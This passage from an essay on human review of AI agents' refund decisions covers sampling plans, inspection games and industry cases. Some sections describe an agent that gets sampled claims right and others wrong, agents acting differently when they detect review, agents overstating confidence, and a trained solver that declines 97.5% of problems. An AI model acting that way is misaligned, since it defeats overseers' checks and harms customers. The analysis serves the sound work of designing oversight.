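Sampling plans have also come under pressure to tolerate fewer errors. A plan that passes a batch with three errors states in writing that the firm accepts some errors. Richter and Lorber describe how Congress and the public came to believe that the Pentagon willingly paid for defective goods, and how officials in the late 1980s moved to plans that pass a batch only if the sample has no errors. Without guidance on using these plans, contractors and government staff often fell back on costly full inspection. A zero-error rule can lead to full inspection because it fails so many batches. With 50 checks a day and an error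 rate of 2%, the retailer would fail on 64% of days.

### What a run of clean checks can prove

Suppose reviewers check n claims and find no errors. If the true error rate were q, the chance of this would be (1 − q)^n, which is close to e^(−q × n) when q is small. Setting that chance to 5% gives

n ≈ 3 / q

so it takes about 300 clean checks to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%, as Lonkar calculated. If reviewers catch only a share d of errors, the number rises to 3 / (d × q), or nearly 4,300 for 0.1% at 70% detection.

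By this measure, the 100 clean claims that end full review under CSP-1 are evidence only that the error rate is below 3%, even if the reviewers are perfect. The protection in Dodge's plan comes from the checks that continue afterwards, so the end of full review doesn't prove that a firm's agents are safe.

Sampling gives little protection against rare, severe failures. Suppose one claim in 100,000 leads the agents to make a $1 million mistake, such as releasing the retailer's customer payment details. That would happen about once every ten weeks. A 10% sample with 70% detection would stop 7% of these failures, and the plan would increase review only after catching one. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 checks without a failure, which means reviewing every claim for 30 weeks or a tenth of them for nearly six years.

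The expected loss from such failures is $10 a claim, so a $2 check on every claim would pay for itself even if reviewers caught only a fifth of them. Reviewers may catch fewer than that, because people are bad at spotting very rare things. A software limit that blocks the action or always holds it for approval is usually better.

Military buyers reached a similar view. The 1989 standard is unsuitable where manufacturers can achieve error rates in parts per million. For characteristics that could endanger people, the Department of Defense requires contractors to use automated screening or a fail-safe process, and allows sampling only to verify the screening. The defence manufacturer General Dynamics OTS, in its rules for suppliers, *Q716 Sampling Procedures* (2020), allows sampling for major and minor characteristics but normally requires inspection of every item for critical ones.

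### How well agents fit the assumptions

#### Model updates

The Department of Defense (1996) issued MIL-STD-1916 to move suppliers from inspection towards preventing defects. The standard allows sampling only while all units have the same configuration and come from a stable process. It requires a return to full inspection if either condition fails or production stops for more than three working days. The rule for a changed product carries over easily to agents, where a new model, a rewritten prompt or a new tool is a change of configuration.

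Restarting costs the retailer little. At error rates between 0.5% and 2%, getting back to 100 clean claims in a row takes 130 to 327 checks on average, or $260 to $650. It is harder to know when to restart, because a retailer that rents its model from another company may not hear about every change, and a new kind of fraud can raise the error rate even when the software hasn't changed.

The formulas describe a long, uninterrupted run, so frequent changes also make them less reliable. In simulations by Mayureesawan, the CSP-1 formulas were very good approximations for runs of at least 2,000 items. The retailer handles that many in a day. A firm whose agent handles 200 insurance cases between updates would need different calculations, and might spend most of each run on full review anyway.

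#### Correlated errors

Agents that share a model and instructions will tend to make the same mistakes. Even so, if reviewers using a single sampling plan draw the sample at random from the whole day's work, the day's chance of passing depends on how many errors it contains, not on where they occur.

CSP-1 is more sensitive to timing. A burst of errors can even help it, because reviewers soon find one and then check everything that follows, but only if they check claims as the agents decide them. Suppose a fault makes every decision wrong and reviewers are an hour behind. At 2,000 claims in an eight-hour day, another 250 decisions go out before anyone reacts, and about 225 of them are outside the sample. MIL-STD-1916 partly addresses this problem by requiring inspectors who find a critical fault during sampling to go back over everything since the last good unit. The retailer could likewise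 reopen recent claims, although it may be unable to take back an agent's emails and bank transfers.

Repetition also weakens the evidence from clean checks. If claims come in groups of ten that are always right or wrong together, 3,000 clean checks provide only as much evidence as 300 independent ones, and the retailer can rule out an error rate of 1% but not 0.1%. The most dangerous repeated error is one that the reviewers share, such as the same misreading of the returns policy. They will almost never catch it, so they will pass almost every instance as a clean claim and the plan won't trigger more review.

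#### Behaviour that differs under review

All these plans depend on the agent being unable to tell which items a person will check. Even the demon behind the 8.2% limit knows only whether full review is on. During the sampling phase, an agent that could identify the sampled claims could get those right and all the others wrong. Its error rate would be 90%, and reviewers would never find an error that returned them to full review.

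Agents' behavior can differ between sampled and unsampled claims without the difference being deliberate. If the retailer's software adds a line about human approval to the prompt for sampled claims, the agents may handle those claims more carefully, and the sample would then understate the error rate of the rest. Approval prompts inherently have this problem, because an agent that has to stop and ask can tell that its action will be reviewed.

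The retailer can avoid most of this by choosing the sample at random after the agents have decided, and by using the same model, instructions and tools for every claim. Hryniewicz lists checking every tenth item as an acceptable way to run Dodge's plan, which was probably true for telephone parts. A random draw is safer when the agent can see claim numbers, and it costs no more. The retailer can also audit some claims that were never in the sample. If their error rate is clearly higher than the sampled claims' error rate before correction, the limits calculated from the sample don't apply.

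## Who pays for a missed error and how people respond to checks

The retailer's calculations leave out the $180 that each missed error costs customers and other people. When agents get 2% of claims wrong, review saves more than it costs only if that $180 is counted.

| | Counting the firm's loss ($120) | Counting the full loss ($300) |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even error rate for a three-minute check | 2.38% | 0.95% |
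| Weekly loss that full review prevents | $16,800 | $42,000 |
| Weekly result after $20,000 in wages | $3,200 worse | $22,000 better |
| Best length of a check | 55 seconds | 3 minutes 12 seconds |
| Escaped errors a week at that length | 138 | 55 |

Full review with three-minute checks costs the retailer a net 32 cents a claim and saves other people $2.52. In the search model, where the retailer can choose the length of its checks, lengthening them from 55 seconds to 3 minutes 12 seconds would cost it about $5,300 a week and save other people about $15,000.

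The gap also affects which claims the retailer checks. The retailer loses money when an agent pays a bad claim, but when an agent refuses a good claim, the retailer keeps the refund and the loss falls on the customer. Suppose the agents pay half of all claims and refuse the other half, with the same error rate in each group. The losses shown below average out to the usual $120 and $300.

| Mistake | Firm's loss | Full loss | Firm's break-even rate | Break-even rate at full loss |
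|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a bad claim | $200 | $200 | 1.43% | 1.43% |
| Refusing a good claim | $40 | $400 | 7.14% | 0.71% |

At a 2% error rate, the retailer makes money by checking payments and loses money by checking refusals. It therefore reviews every payment and no refusals, even though checking a refusal prevents twice as much harm as checking a payment.

### How other people's losses reach the firm

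Liability, insurance, reputation and contracts can each return some of the $180 to the retailer. If a share t comes back, the firm's loss is

L = $120 + t × $180

Three-minute checks on every claim break even when L is about $143, so t only has to reach 13%. A little liability can therefore change the decision from checking no claims to checking all of them, but it has less effect on how long each check should last. When t is 13%, the best check lasts about 1 minute 20 seconds, less than half as long as the full loss would justify.

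Liability raises the retailer's costs only when someone traces an error to it. If the retailer must fully compensate victims but they trace only one error in ten, liability adds $18 to L, and full review still loses money. Each traced error would have to cost the retailer $1,800 to add the whole $180. Customers may never learn that a refusal was a mistake, so t could be close to zero for those errors, however strict the law is.

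Insurance can encourage or discourage review. Suppose the retailer owes the full $180 to other people for every error and insures itself against those claims. If the premium is the same however much it reviews, an escaped error costs the retailer only $120 again, and full review loses $3,200 a week. If the insurer instead charges for the claims it expects, the premium is $36,000 a week without review and $10,800 with full review, before the insurer's own costs. The $25,200 saving more than covers the loss. The insurer would have to measure detection, perhaps with seeded errors, because a discount based on the review rate alone would also go to a retailer whose reviewers approve everything.

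Catalini and colleagues call the uncounted loss a market failure and want liability rules that make firms bear the cost of rare, severe failures. Their theory also predicts that companies will compete by guaranteeing what their agents do, a business they call "Liability-as-a-Service". The value of such a guarantee is limited by how well the guarantor can price the risk.

Reputation works best for errors that customers notice and talk about. Contracts work best when the customer is a business that can check the work and demand compensation, which few people claiming a refund can do.

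The retailer may also have a contract with the vendor that supplies its agents. If the vendor pays for errors, it has more reason to improve the agents, but the retailer has less reason to check them. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models a similar trade-off. Independent audits lead vendors to do more to prevent harm, and the firms that deploy their systems respond by monitoring less. If A is the effect of audits on the vendor's effort when monitoring stays the same, the overall effect is

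A / D

where D is greater than 1 and rises with how sharply the deploying firms cut back. If D were 1.5, a third of the improvement in the vendor's effort would disappear. In the model, the response can weaken the improvement but never reverse it.

### Why some losses never reach the firm

A firm can't lose more than it has. In the rare failure from the discussion of sampling, one claim in 100,000 causes $1 million of damage, an expected loss of $10 a claim. But if the retailer would go bankrupt after losing $150,000, its own expected loss is $1.50 a claim, so a $2 check isn't worth buying even if the reviewer catches every error. Higher damages wouldn't change this, because the retailer couldn't pay them. Compulsory insurance might, if the insurer covered the whole loss and charged less to firms that check.

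Competition on price and speed is another obstacle. Customers would pay 32 cents more per claim for review that saves them most of $2.52, but they can't see how carefully a retailer reviews its agents' decisions. A rival that skips review can charge less and answer sooner, and its customers discover the difference late or never. Catalini and colleagues want liability partly to keep reckless firms from driving out careful ones.

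### Firms that review too much

Some firms may make the opposite mistake. Part of a firm's loss can be another firm's gain, as when a customer moves to a rival that serves them equally well. If $60 of the retailer's $120 loss were profit lost in this way, the full loss would be $240, not $300. The break-even rate at full loss would rise from 0.95% to 1.19%. That doesn't change the answer here, but a similar adjustment could for a firm whose losses are mostly damage to its reputation.

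Blame can have a larger effect. Suppose the agents' error rate has fallen to 0.5%, so that full review costs more than it saves, even counting the full loss from each error. A manager who fears a news story or losing their job might treat each escaped error as a $1,000 loss. Reviewers catch 35 errors each week, which the manager would count as $35,000 saved, so the manager keeps checking everything.

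Deming describes a television maker that tested every circuit although almost none were bad. His example shows that firms can inspect too much, though it doesn't establish that blame was the reason. The Pentagon's move to zero-error sampling plans after public criticism is a closer parallel to inspection driven by blame.

The same firm can review some decisions too much and others too little. People are more likely to blame a manager for a large payment to a fraudster than for a hundred small refusals that nobody traces, so a firm might check payments twice and never check refusals. For agents that make many small decisions, too little review seems the more likely problem overall, because most of their errors are hard to see.

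### What reviewers and managers gain from speed

Even a firm that bears the full loss gets careful review only if its staff have a reason to be careful. If the retailer pays reviewers $2 a claim instead of $40 an hour, someone who spends three minutes on each claim still earns $40 an hour, but someone who spends one minute earns $120. One-minute checks catch about 33% of errors, so the retailer pays the same $20,000 a week for fewer than half the corrections. The break-even error rate rises to about 5% when only the firm's loss is counted and 2.02% when everyone's losses are. At the agents' 2% error rate, review now costs slightly more than it saves, even counting everyone's losses.

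Ranking reviewers by how many claims they finish has a similar effect. If they all speed up equally, the ranking stays the same and only the detection rate changes.

Paying reviewers for each error they report creates a different problem, because a reviewer can collect every payment by rejecting every claim. The retailer would need to deduct pay for false alarms, which requires knowing the right answers. It knows them for cases it plants itself, so it can mix seeded errors with planted correct decisions. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a related result by David Rahman, who showed that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest.

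Managers can have poor incentives too, since they see delays long before they see escaped errors. If only a quarter of the firm's loss counts against the manager who sets the review rate, that manager will act as if an escaped error costs $30. The break-even error rate is then 9.5%.

Senior managers may not be able to correct this by counting detected problems. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that hires someone to monitor others but can see only how many offenders the monitor detects. Light and heavy monitoring can produce the same count, because heavy monitoring deters offences and leaves fewer to find. For instance, if 80% of people offend when the monitor checks 20% of them, and 20% offend when the monitor checks 80%, the monitor catches 16% of people either way. In such cases, a monitor who dislikes the work will provide only the lower level of monitoring. Raising the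 expected punishment can weaken deterrence, because it lowers the most monitoring the authority can obtain. A monitor who cares strongly about stopping offences will provide only high levels, which might be another reason for over-review.

### The inspection game

A supervisor can audit the reviewers, but then has to decide how often. Suppose a reviewer can skip a day's checks by approving everything, and the easier day is worth $20 to them. If the supervisor audits that day and finds out, the reviewer loses a $100 bonus. Then

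reviewer's expected gain from skipping = $20 − audit rate × $100

so skipping is unprofitable if the supervisor audits more than 20% of days. An audit takes an hour and costs $40. Suppose that catching a skipped day is worth $400 to the retailer, which can correct the errors and deal with the reviewer. Then

retailer's expected gain from an audit = skipping rate × $400 − $40

If the supervisor audited every day, nobody would skip and the audits would be a waste of money. If the supervisor never audited, everyone would skip and each audit would be well worth its cost. Neither situation lasts. The only stable combination, known as a Nash equilibrium, leaves both sides with nothing to gain by changing:

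audit rate = gain from skipping / penalty = 20 / 100 = 20%

skipping rate = cost of an audit / value of catching a skipped day = 40 / 400 = 10%

The penalty appears only in the formula for the audit rate. Doubling it to $200 therefore halves the audit rate to 10% and leaves the skipping rate at 10%, a result economists call the paradox of penalties. The larger penalty would discourage skipping at first, but audits would then catch too little of it to justify their cost. The supervisor would do fewer audits, and skipping would become attractive again.

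*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) describes the general principle that each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour. To reduce skipping, the retailer has to make audits cheaper or gain more from catching a skipped day. Liability increases that gain. If the gain rose in proportion to the loss from an escaped error, from $400 to $1,000, the skipping rate would fall from 10% to 4%.

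#### Why it helps to commit in advance

The paradox disappears if the retailer can commit to an audit rate and its reviewers believe it. The 13 reviewers work a combined 65 days a week, and auditing just over 20% of those days would deter all of them from skipping. That takes about 13 audits a week, at a cost of $520. Raising the penalty to $200 would let the retailer deter everyone with half as many audits.

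In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove a version of this for benefit agencies and lenders that announce their audit rates in advance. The "agents" are applicants, not AI systems. An auditor that commits to its rates is never worse off when penalties rise or audits get cheaper. One of their examples is Virginia, where drivers caught evading a toll owe the toll plus a fee of up to $100. On a $5 toll with the maximum fee, evasion stops being worthwhile once the state catches more than one evader in 21. Das and colleagues assume that people who are indifferent do whatever is worst for the auditor, so an audit rate exactly at the threshold would not deter them.

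The promise is hard to keep because, when deterrence works, the retailer's 13 audits a week find nothing, and a manager looking for savings sees $520 spent without result. If the manager quietly stops the audits, reviewers will eventually notice and the inspection game starts again. The retailer could make its promise more believable by hiring an outside auditor for a fixed number of audits, and a legal minimum would have a similar effect. Agarwal and colleagues note that a separately rewarded supervisor can restore commitment, although the supervisor may then collude with the people being audited.

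Audits are also sometimes wrong. If an audit catches 80% of skipped days but wrongly condemns 10% of careful ones, skipping raises the chance of a penalty after an audit by only 70 percentage points. The audit rate needed to deter skipping then rises from 20% to about 29%. A firm could avoid the extra audits by raising the penalty, but people who were wrongly condemned would face the larger penalty too.

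### How people behave in the laboratory

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced an experiment to test whether people respond to penalties this way. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports two experiments with 196 people. In each round, two players could steal from each other, and each had an inspector. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Inspectors spent 5 points to inspect and earned 10 if they exposed a theft. The fine rose from 6 points to 25 halfway through the 30 rounds of the first experiment, and fell from 25 to 6 halfway through the second.

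The ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds.

| | Predicted | Fine rises | Fine falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts, low fine | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Thefts, high fine | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspections, low fine | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspections, high fine | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors inspected less when the fine was high, but the drop was much smaller than predicted, and the higher fine also reduced theft. Nobody's behaviour was close to all or nothing. In the experiment where the fine rose, a thief facing the low fine gained 5 points and lost about 3 on average in penalties, yet more than a third of players typically didn't steal. Under the high fine, the average penalty was 8 to 10 points, and a third or more still stole.

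Rauhut and Junker reproduced these patterns in a simulation where about half of each decision was random. They conclude that penalties deter people because people don't calculate perfectly. They acknowledge that the result depends on the kind of randomness they chose, but the experiments suggest that harsher discipline would somewhat reduce skipping at the retailer but also lead to fewer audits.

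Other experiments found that people respond to enforcement, though not quite as theory predicts. In Friesen (2009), *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, increasing the severity of a penalty deterred people more than an equivalent increase in its probability. Studies of actual crime have tended to find the reverse, so a firm shouldn't rely on severity alone. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, used participants' records to move them between two groups with different inspection rates and fines, much as sampling plans raise and lower the level of review. Compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicted.

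Cochard, Le Gallo and Franckx (2015), in *Regulation of Pollution in the Laboratory*, studied what happens when an agency can announce a high inspection rate and then secretly carry out fewer inspections. Letting the agency measure overall pollution before it inspected individual polluters made enforcement more efficient, but by less than expected when the agency couldn't commit to its announced rate. The retailer's equivalent would be to estimate how many errors are getting past review overall before deciding which reviewers to audit.

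### Auditing an AI agent instead of a person

Agarwal and colleagues apply the inspection game to training. In their experiment, an AI model called the solver writes code or declines to answer, and a second model, the auditor, tries to write a test that the code fails. Both learn from rewards. In theory, a larger penalty for the solver again lowers the equilibrium audit rate without changing how often the solver behaves well. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use a controller that switches between eight sets of rewards during training and favours the ones that have recently worked best.

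The solver submitted wrong code on 61.9% of all its tries at the start of training and 28.6% at the end, with the total including tries where it declined to answer. With fixed rewards, the rate stayed near 60%. On 400 problems from another benchmark, the solver submitted wrong code for 57%, compared with 84% for a version trained on simple fixed rewards, but the solver also declined far more often and solved fewer problems overall. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small model once under each method, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

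An agent's stated confidence can also become unreliable if high confidence lets its work skip review. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) considers an overseer who announces an approval rule in advance to an agent that reports its own confidence. Under some conditions, the best rule is a cut-off. For example, suppose a firm wants to pass only work that is at least 80% likely to be right, and the penalty for overstating confidence by more than 10 points outweighs the agent's benefit from approval. The firm can set the cut-off at 90%. An agent that is 80% sure will claim 90% and pass, while one that is 75% sure won't exaggerate enough to pass. If the agent were willing to overstate by 30 points, no cut-off could keep out all the work below 80%.

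The comparison with a person who fears a penalty has limits, though. A reviewer who hears that audits will double next week can become more careful immediately, because they have a bonus or a job to lose. Agarwal and colleagues say an agent has an incentive only in the sense that training makes a behaviour more likely. More audits won't make the retailer's agents more careful unless someone uses the results to retrain them or change their instructions. Telling the agents about the audits might have some effect, but that would depend on their training, and the retailer would have to test it.

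Training can also reinforce an unwanted way of avoiding mistakes. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver without an auditor and gave it a small reward for declining, it almost never wrote wrong code because it declined 97.5% of the problems. Two models in training also may not settle at the rates in the formulas. Training doesn't reliably bring them to that equilibrium, so errors and audits may keep rising and falling in turn.

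When a retailer rents its agents, the vendor is the party that has money to lose and can retrain them. A contract that makes the vendor pay for errors therefore works more like a fine than any audit of the agents alone.

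## What happened to inspection in other industries under pressure for output

Meat plants, aircraft factories, insurers and banks came under pressure to check more work with fewer people long before anyone used AI agents, so their experience is a rough test of the models. If the models are right, organisations will cut review most readily where someone else bears the loss, they will shorten checks before dropping them unless each check takes a long time to start, and their own records will show little of the effect. Four of the five cases below became public through lawsuits, leaked documents or an accident. The fifth is a randomised trial in Swedish breast screening, where a large cut in review seems to have done no harm.

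### Meat plants: fewer seconds per carcass

In the United States, government inspectors from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) must examine every pig and chicken that a commercial plant slaughters, so a plant can run its line only as fast as inspection allows. FSIS long limited pig plants to 1,106 animals an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. According to FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS)* (2026), the agency lifted that limit in 2019 for plants that joined a new inspection system. In the new system, plant employees sort the animals and trim the carcasses before a government inspector sees them, and inspectors do more of their work away from the line. A large plant that once had up to seven inspectors on a line now has at most three.

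A meatpackers' union sued, and in March 2021 a federal court restored the limit because FSIS had asked the public about worker safety and then ignored the answers. The court didn't find that faster lines were dangerous, and it left the smaller inspection crews in place. Since 2022, six plants that slaughter about 19% of the country's market hogs have had waivers to run at between 1,206 and 1,450 hogs an hour, which at the top speed is one every 2.5 seconds.

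Under the older rules for chicken plants, an inspector examined at most 35 birds a minute, or 1.7 seconds a bird. In 2014, the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) introduced a system that puts one government inspector on a line that can run at 140 birds a minute, or 0.43 seconds a bird. According to Hogan Lovells' *USDA proposes to increase line speeds for young chicken turkey and swine*, FSIS had first proposed 175, the top speed in its pilot project, and it gave waivers to the 20 chicken plants in the pilot.

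In February 2026 FSIS proposed to end the line-speed limit for pork again and to raise the limits for poultry, so that plants would no longer need waivers. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) says inspectors will still examine every carcass, and they could slow a line that was moving too fast for them to do so. Coverage would therefore stay at 100%, but inspectors would have less time for each carcass. A final rule on pork that took effect in July 2026 more directly reduced how thorough the checks are. According to Congress.wiki's *Visual Post-Mortem Inspection in Swine Slaughter Establishments* (2026), plant employees in the new system no longer have to cut into lymph nodes and feel the organs before the government inspection.

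PolicyRisk's *USDA Tells Pig Inspectors* reports that FSIS has a reason besides cost for that change, which is its view that cutting and handling can spread bacteria from one carcass to the next. Inspectors condemned only 0.06% of pigs between 2012 and 2023, about one in 1,600. If the prevalence effect works on a slaughter line as it does in baggage screening, inspectors probably miss a sizable share of cases that rare, whether or not they cut into the carcasses.

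#### The dispute over contamination

FSIS argues that faster lines haven't made pork less safe. Between March 2022 and February 2025, its inspectors recorded general sanitation violations in 0.73% of their checks at the six waiver plants and in 5.86% at large traditional plants. The waiver plants did worse on two of the six rules FSIS compared (recordkeeping and monitoring safety controls), but by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. The waiver plants' own tests found Salmonella on 1.63% of chilled carcasses, about the same as the 1.66% that a national survey estimated in 2010–11.

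These figures are weak evidence about the effect of speed. The six plants already had far fewer sanitation violations than traditional plants in 2020–21, but the court's order hadn't taken effect then, so they were free to run fast in both periods and there is no slow period to compare. The plants also applied for their waivers and needed a clean record to get them, including three years without a citation from the workplace safety regulator. FSIS says every plant in the new system met the food-safety conditions, so those conditions excluded none of them. Still, a plant that joins a new system and then volunteers for a monitored trial may be better run than most.

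The Salmonella survey was more than ten years old, and its margin of error ran from 0.82% to 2.51%. Inspectors also can't see Salmonella on a carcass. To learn how the lost time affects inspection, FSIS would need to know how many diseased or dirty carcasses an inspector misses with 2.5 seconds per carcass and with 3.3. Neither violation rates nor bacterial tests measure that.

The earlier evidence has a similar gap. FSIS relied partly on a pilot at five pig plants to argue that inspectors could work above the limit. In 2013 those plants ran at 885 to 1,295 pigs an hour, averaging 1,099, slightly below the limit. For chickens, FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Cox in which higher line speed did not predict more Salmonella. That is some evidence against a large effect, but it again concerns a hazard inspectors can't see.

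#### The dispute over injuries

The evidence on workers is better, because researchers measured the same jobs at different speeds, enrolling 574 workers at the six waiver plants. Faster lines had no effect on the risk of muscle and joint disorders, or came with a lower risk, at five of the plants, and came with a higher risk at the sixth. The number of pieces each worker handled per minute predicted the risk better than line speed did. A plant can therefore speed up without raising this risk if it adds enough staff, although saving labour is one of the reasons to speed up.

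Both the industry and the unions find support in this evidence. The National Provisioner, a trade magazine, reports the industry's argument that a parallel poultry study found no link between injuries and the speed of the line that removes the organs, and that poultry injuries have fallen 90% in 30 years. That decline has many possible causes, so it is weak evidence about speed. WLJ reports that unions expect faster lines to cause more injuries, while the National Chicken Council replies that the part of the line that would speed up is almost entirely automated. The work after that point is less automated, and whether it gets faster depends on staffing.

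FSIS estimates that its pork proposal would benefit the industry by about $262 million a year (its central estimate) and the agency itself by $1.6 million. The only costs in its summary are $9.7 million a year for the industry. The summary includes no costs for injured workers or sick customers. That is consistent with the agency's position that faster lines harm neither, but the total depends on that position being right. FSIS would also drop the yearly statement in which plants confirm that they monitor working conditions.

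### Boeing: from every part to one in a hundred

Tauber Institute for Global Operations' *Re-Engineering Quality Inspection Processes via ML-Enabled Toolkit* (2021) describes a student project at Boeing on the 737, which goes through thousands of inspections per airplane. An inspection took 90 minutes on average from request to completion, and the mechanic spent 51 of those minutes waiting for an inspector. The students estimated that cutting this delay by a fifth would save up to 120 hours of mechanics' labour per plane, or up to 3,720 hours a month at the planned rate of 31 planes. Their remedy was software that predicts where mechanics will need an inspector next, which shortens the wait without removing any checks.

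Two years earlier, Boeing had started removing inspections. Bend Bulletin's *Boeing overhauls quality controls* (2019), a reprint of a Seattle Times report, says the company told its machinists' union that it would eliminate thousands of inspections and about 450 inspector positions that year, and perhaps as many again in 2020. Boeing had just over 3,000 inspectors in the Seattle area. The company's rationale was that better tools would help mechanics get the work right and confirm it themselves. Inspectors who used to check every part would check one in 100 or one in 1,000. An internal document for managers gave "wait time is eliminated" as another reason.

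Boeing's head of quality defended the plan by saying that inspections were at best 87% effective. That is very good compared with the reviewers in earlier sections, and it makes the cut look larger. If inspectors check everything and catch 87% of defects, 13 in 100 get past them. If they check only one part in 100, about 99 in 100 defects get past. To keep the number getting through the same, the new tools would have to reduce the defects mechanics make by 87%. Boeing's own chart showed recorded defects per plane falling by 20% between 2017 and 2018. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Boeing said it was removing checks only from processes that rarely went wrong, and later tests catch some defects.

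Even the 20% figure was disputed. The Herald's *Boeing revamps quality control* reports that the union accused managers of pressing inspectors to have defects fixed without recording them, then using the lower count to justify fewer inspections. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirmed some cases of unrecorded repairs, which Boeing called isolated. A defect count can't settle whether inspection is still necessary if the people who want less inspection can influence the count. Gates's *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts* reports that in February 2019, inspectors pointed to a quality audit that had missed one of its targets. Boeing replied that the audit had done its job by finding a problem.

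#### What the regulator found

The FAA objected several times. *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee's Inquiry into Boeing's Safety and Quality Practices* (2024), a memo by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, lists a warning in 2016, three letters in November 2017 and another in May 2021. In the 2021 letter, the FAA wrote that Boeing had given inspection authority to production workers without the right training or certification, and that it could find no process by which Boeing decided that removing a mandatory inspection was justified. This is the clearest evidence in any of the cases that an organisation cut review without first working out what the cut would do.

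The number of inspectors Boeing cut is less clear. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024) says that Boeing eliminated 900 in 2019 and 2020. *Before Boeing CEO Hearing, Senate Releases New Claims of 737 Max Fraud* (2024), a Seattle Times article reprinted by AviationPros, says Boeing later largely dropped its plan to cut them. Boeing's removal of inspections is better documented. Staffing also seems to have varied between factories. John Barnett, a former quality manager who became a whistleblower, testified that an inspector covered about nine mechanics near Seattle, but that he had seen one try to cover 50 to 100 in South Carolina.

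The FAA also lets approved employees of manufacturers such as Boeing certify parts of a design on its behalf, which saves the agency from hiring its own engineers for the job. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure criticised this arrangement in its 2020 report on the 737 MAX, after two of the planes crashed and killed 346 people. The report cited a 2016 company survey in which 39% of the Boeing staff who did this work perceived undue pressure. Certifying a design is different from checking that a mechanic has fitted the bolts, but in both cases the reviewer's employer loses money when the review takes longer.

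#### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit came off an Alaska Airlines 737 soon after take-off. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), found that four bolts had been missing since the plane left the factory.

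Workers had opened the panel in September 2023 to repair some rivets. Boeing's rules required a record of the removal, which would have triggered an inspection when someone closed the panel. Nobody created the record, so nobody inspected the work, because even a 100% inspection rule covers only work that someone has entered in the system. An inspector later gave the final approval for the area, but her job at that step was to confirm that the rivet paperwork was complete, and she didn't look at the plane.

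The NTSB named inadequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause, and its evidence doesn't show that the 2019 cuts were to blame. No inspection was due, so more inspectors would have helped only if one of them had happened to notice the panel. The loss of experience after the pandemic seems more relevant. The one door specialist who usually opened these panels had about 25 years' experience and was on leave. The four colleagues whom investigators interviewed had each worked on 737 doors for less than two years. Boeing never assessed the risk of relying on so many new workers.

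There had been warnings about Boeing's instructions for removing parts. The company had revised them 11 times in ten years, and they featured in 16 compliance cases between 2018 and 2023. Yet FAA inspectors who audited the factory in the year before September 2023 alleged 68 violations and mentioned the instructions in none of them.

After the accident, the FAA audited Boeing for six weeks and alleged 97 violations. In a company survey that May, only 47% of respondents agreed that schedule pressure did not lower their team's standards. The same Senate memo quotes Boeing's new quality chief on the earlier removal of inspections: "We are undoing much of what was done there". She also said Boeing hadn't properly assessed the risks. Boeing now has to assess the risk before it hands an inspection over to production staff, and a second approver has to agree. The FAA took no action on planes already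 in service that had gone through the weaker checks.

Boeing's mistakes eventually led the FAA to cap 737 production at 38 a month, and CBS News reported that the cap was still in force in June 2025. Boeing has since begun random audits of documented removals, according to its *Strengthening Safety & Quality*, but the removal that caused the accident was not documented. A planned design change should do more, because it works even when the paperwork is missing. It adds devices that stop workers from fitting the wall panel over a door plug that isn't secure.

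### Cigna: doctors who signed in batches

Health insurers save money by rejecting claims and by having doctors spend less time reading them. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes how the American insurer Cigna did both. Its software compared the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two weren't on a list of accepted pairs, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject a whole batch with one signature. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

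That is about 100 hours of doctors' time. Five minutes a claim would have taken 25,000 hours. If the doctors searched for errors at the same rate as the retailer's reviewers, they would find 0.8% of them in 1.2 seconds, though in practice 1.2 seconds isn't long enough to open a file.

There are no public data on how many of the refusals were wrong. Cigna says the software simply checks codes on common, low-cost tests, speeds up payment, and denies nobody care because the review happens after treatment. Some of that is plausible. A doctor may have little to add when a claim's codes don't match, and the same answer may be right for a whole batch of identical mismatches. But a patient whose claim is refused after treatment can still be billed, and a list of codes can't reveal an unusual medical reason for a test.

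Appeals are a poor guide to the error rate because so few people make them. When Cigna considered adding one nervous-system test to the list, it expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Like the retailer, the insurer keeps the money from a wrongful refusal unless someone objects. A careful check costs it the doctor's wages, plus the claim itself if the doctor approves it.

Patients sued within months of the article. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a federal judge in California dismissed some of the claims in March 2025 but let others go ahead, including the claim that Cigna broke its duty to members by leaving to software a decision that their plans reserved for a medical director. The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, so the ruling doesn't establish that any particular refusal was wrong. The company's own records are strong evidence that review was shallow, but there is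 little evidence about how that affected patients.

### Foreclosure: affidavits that nobody read

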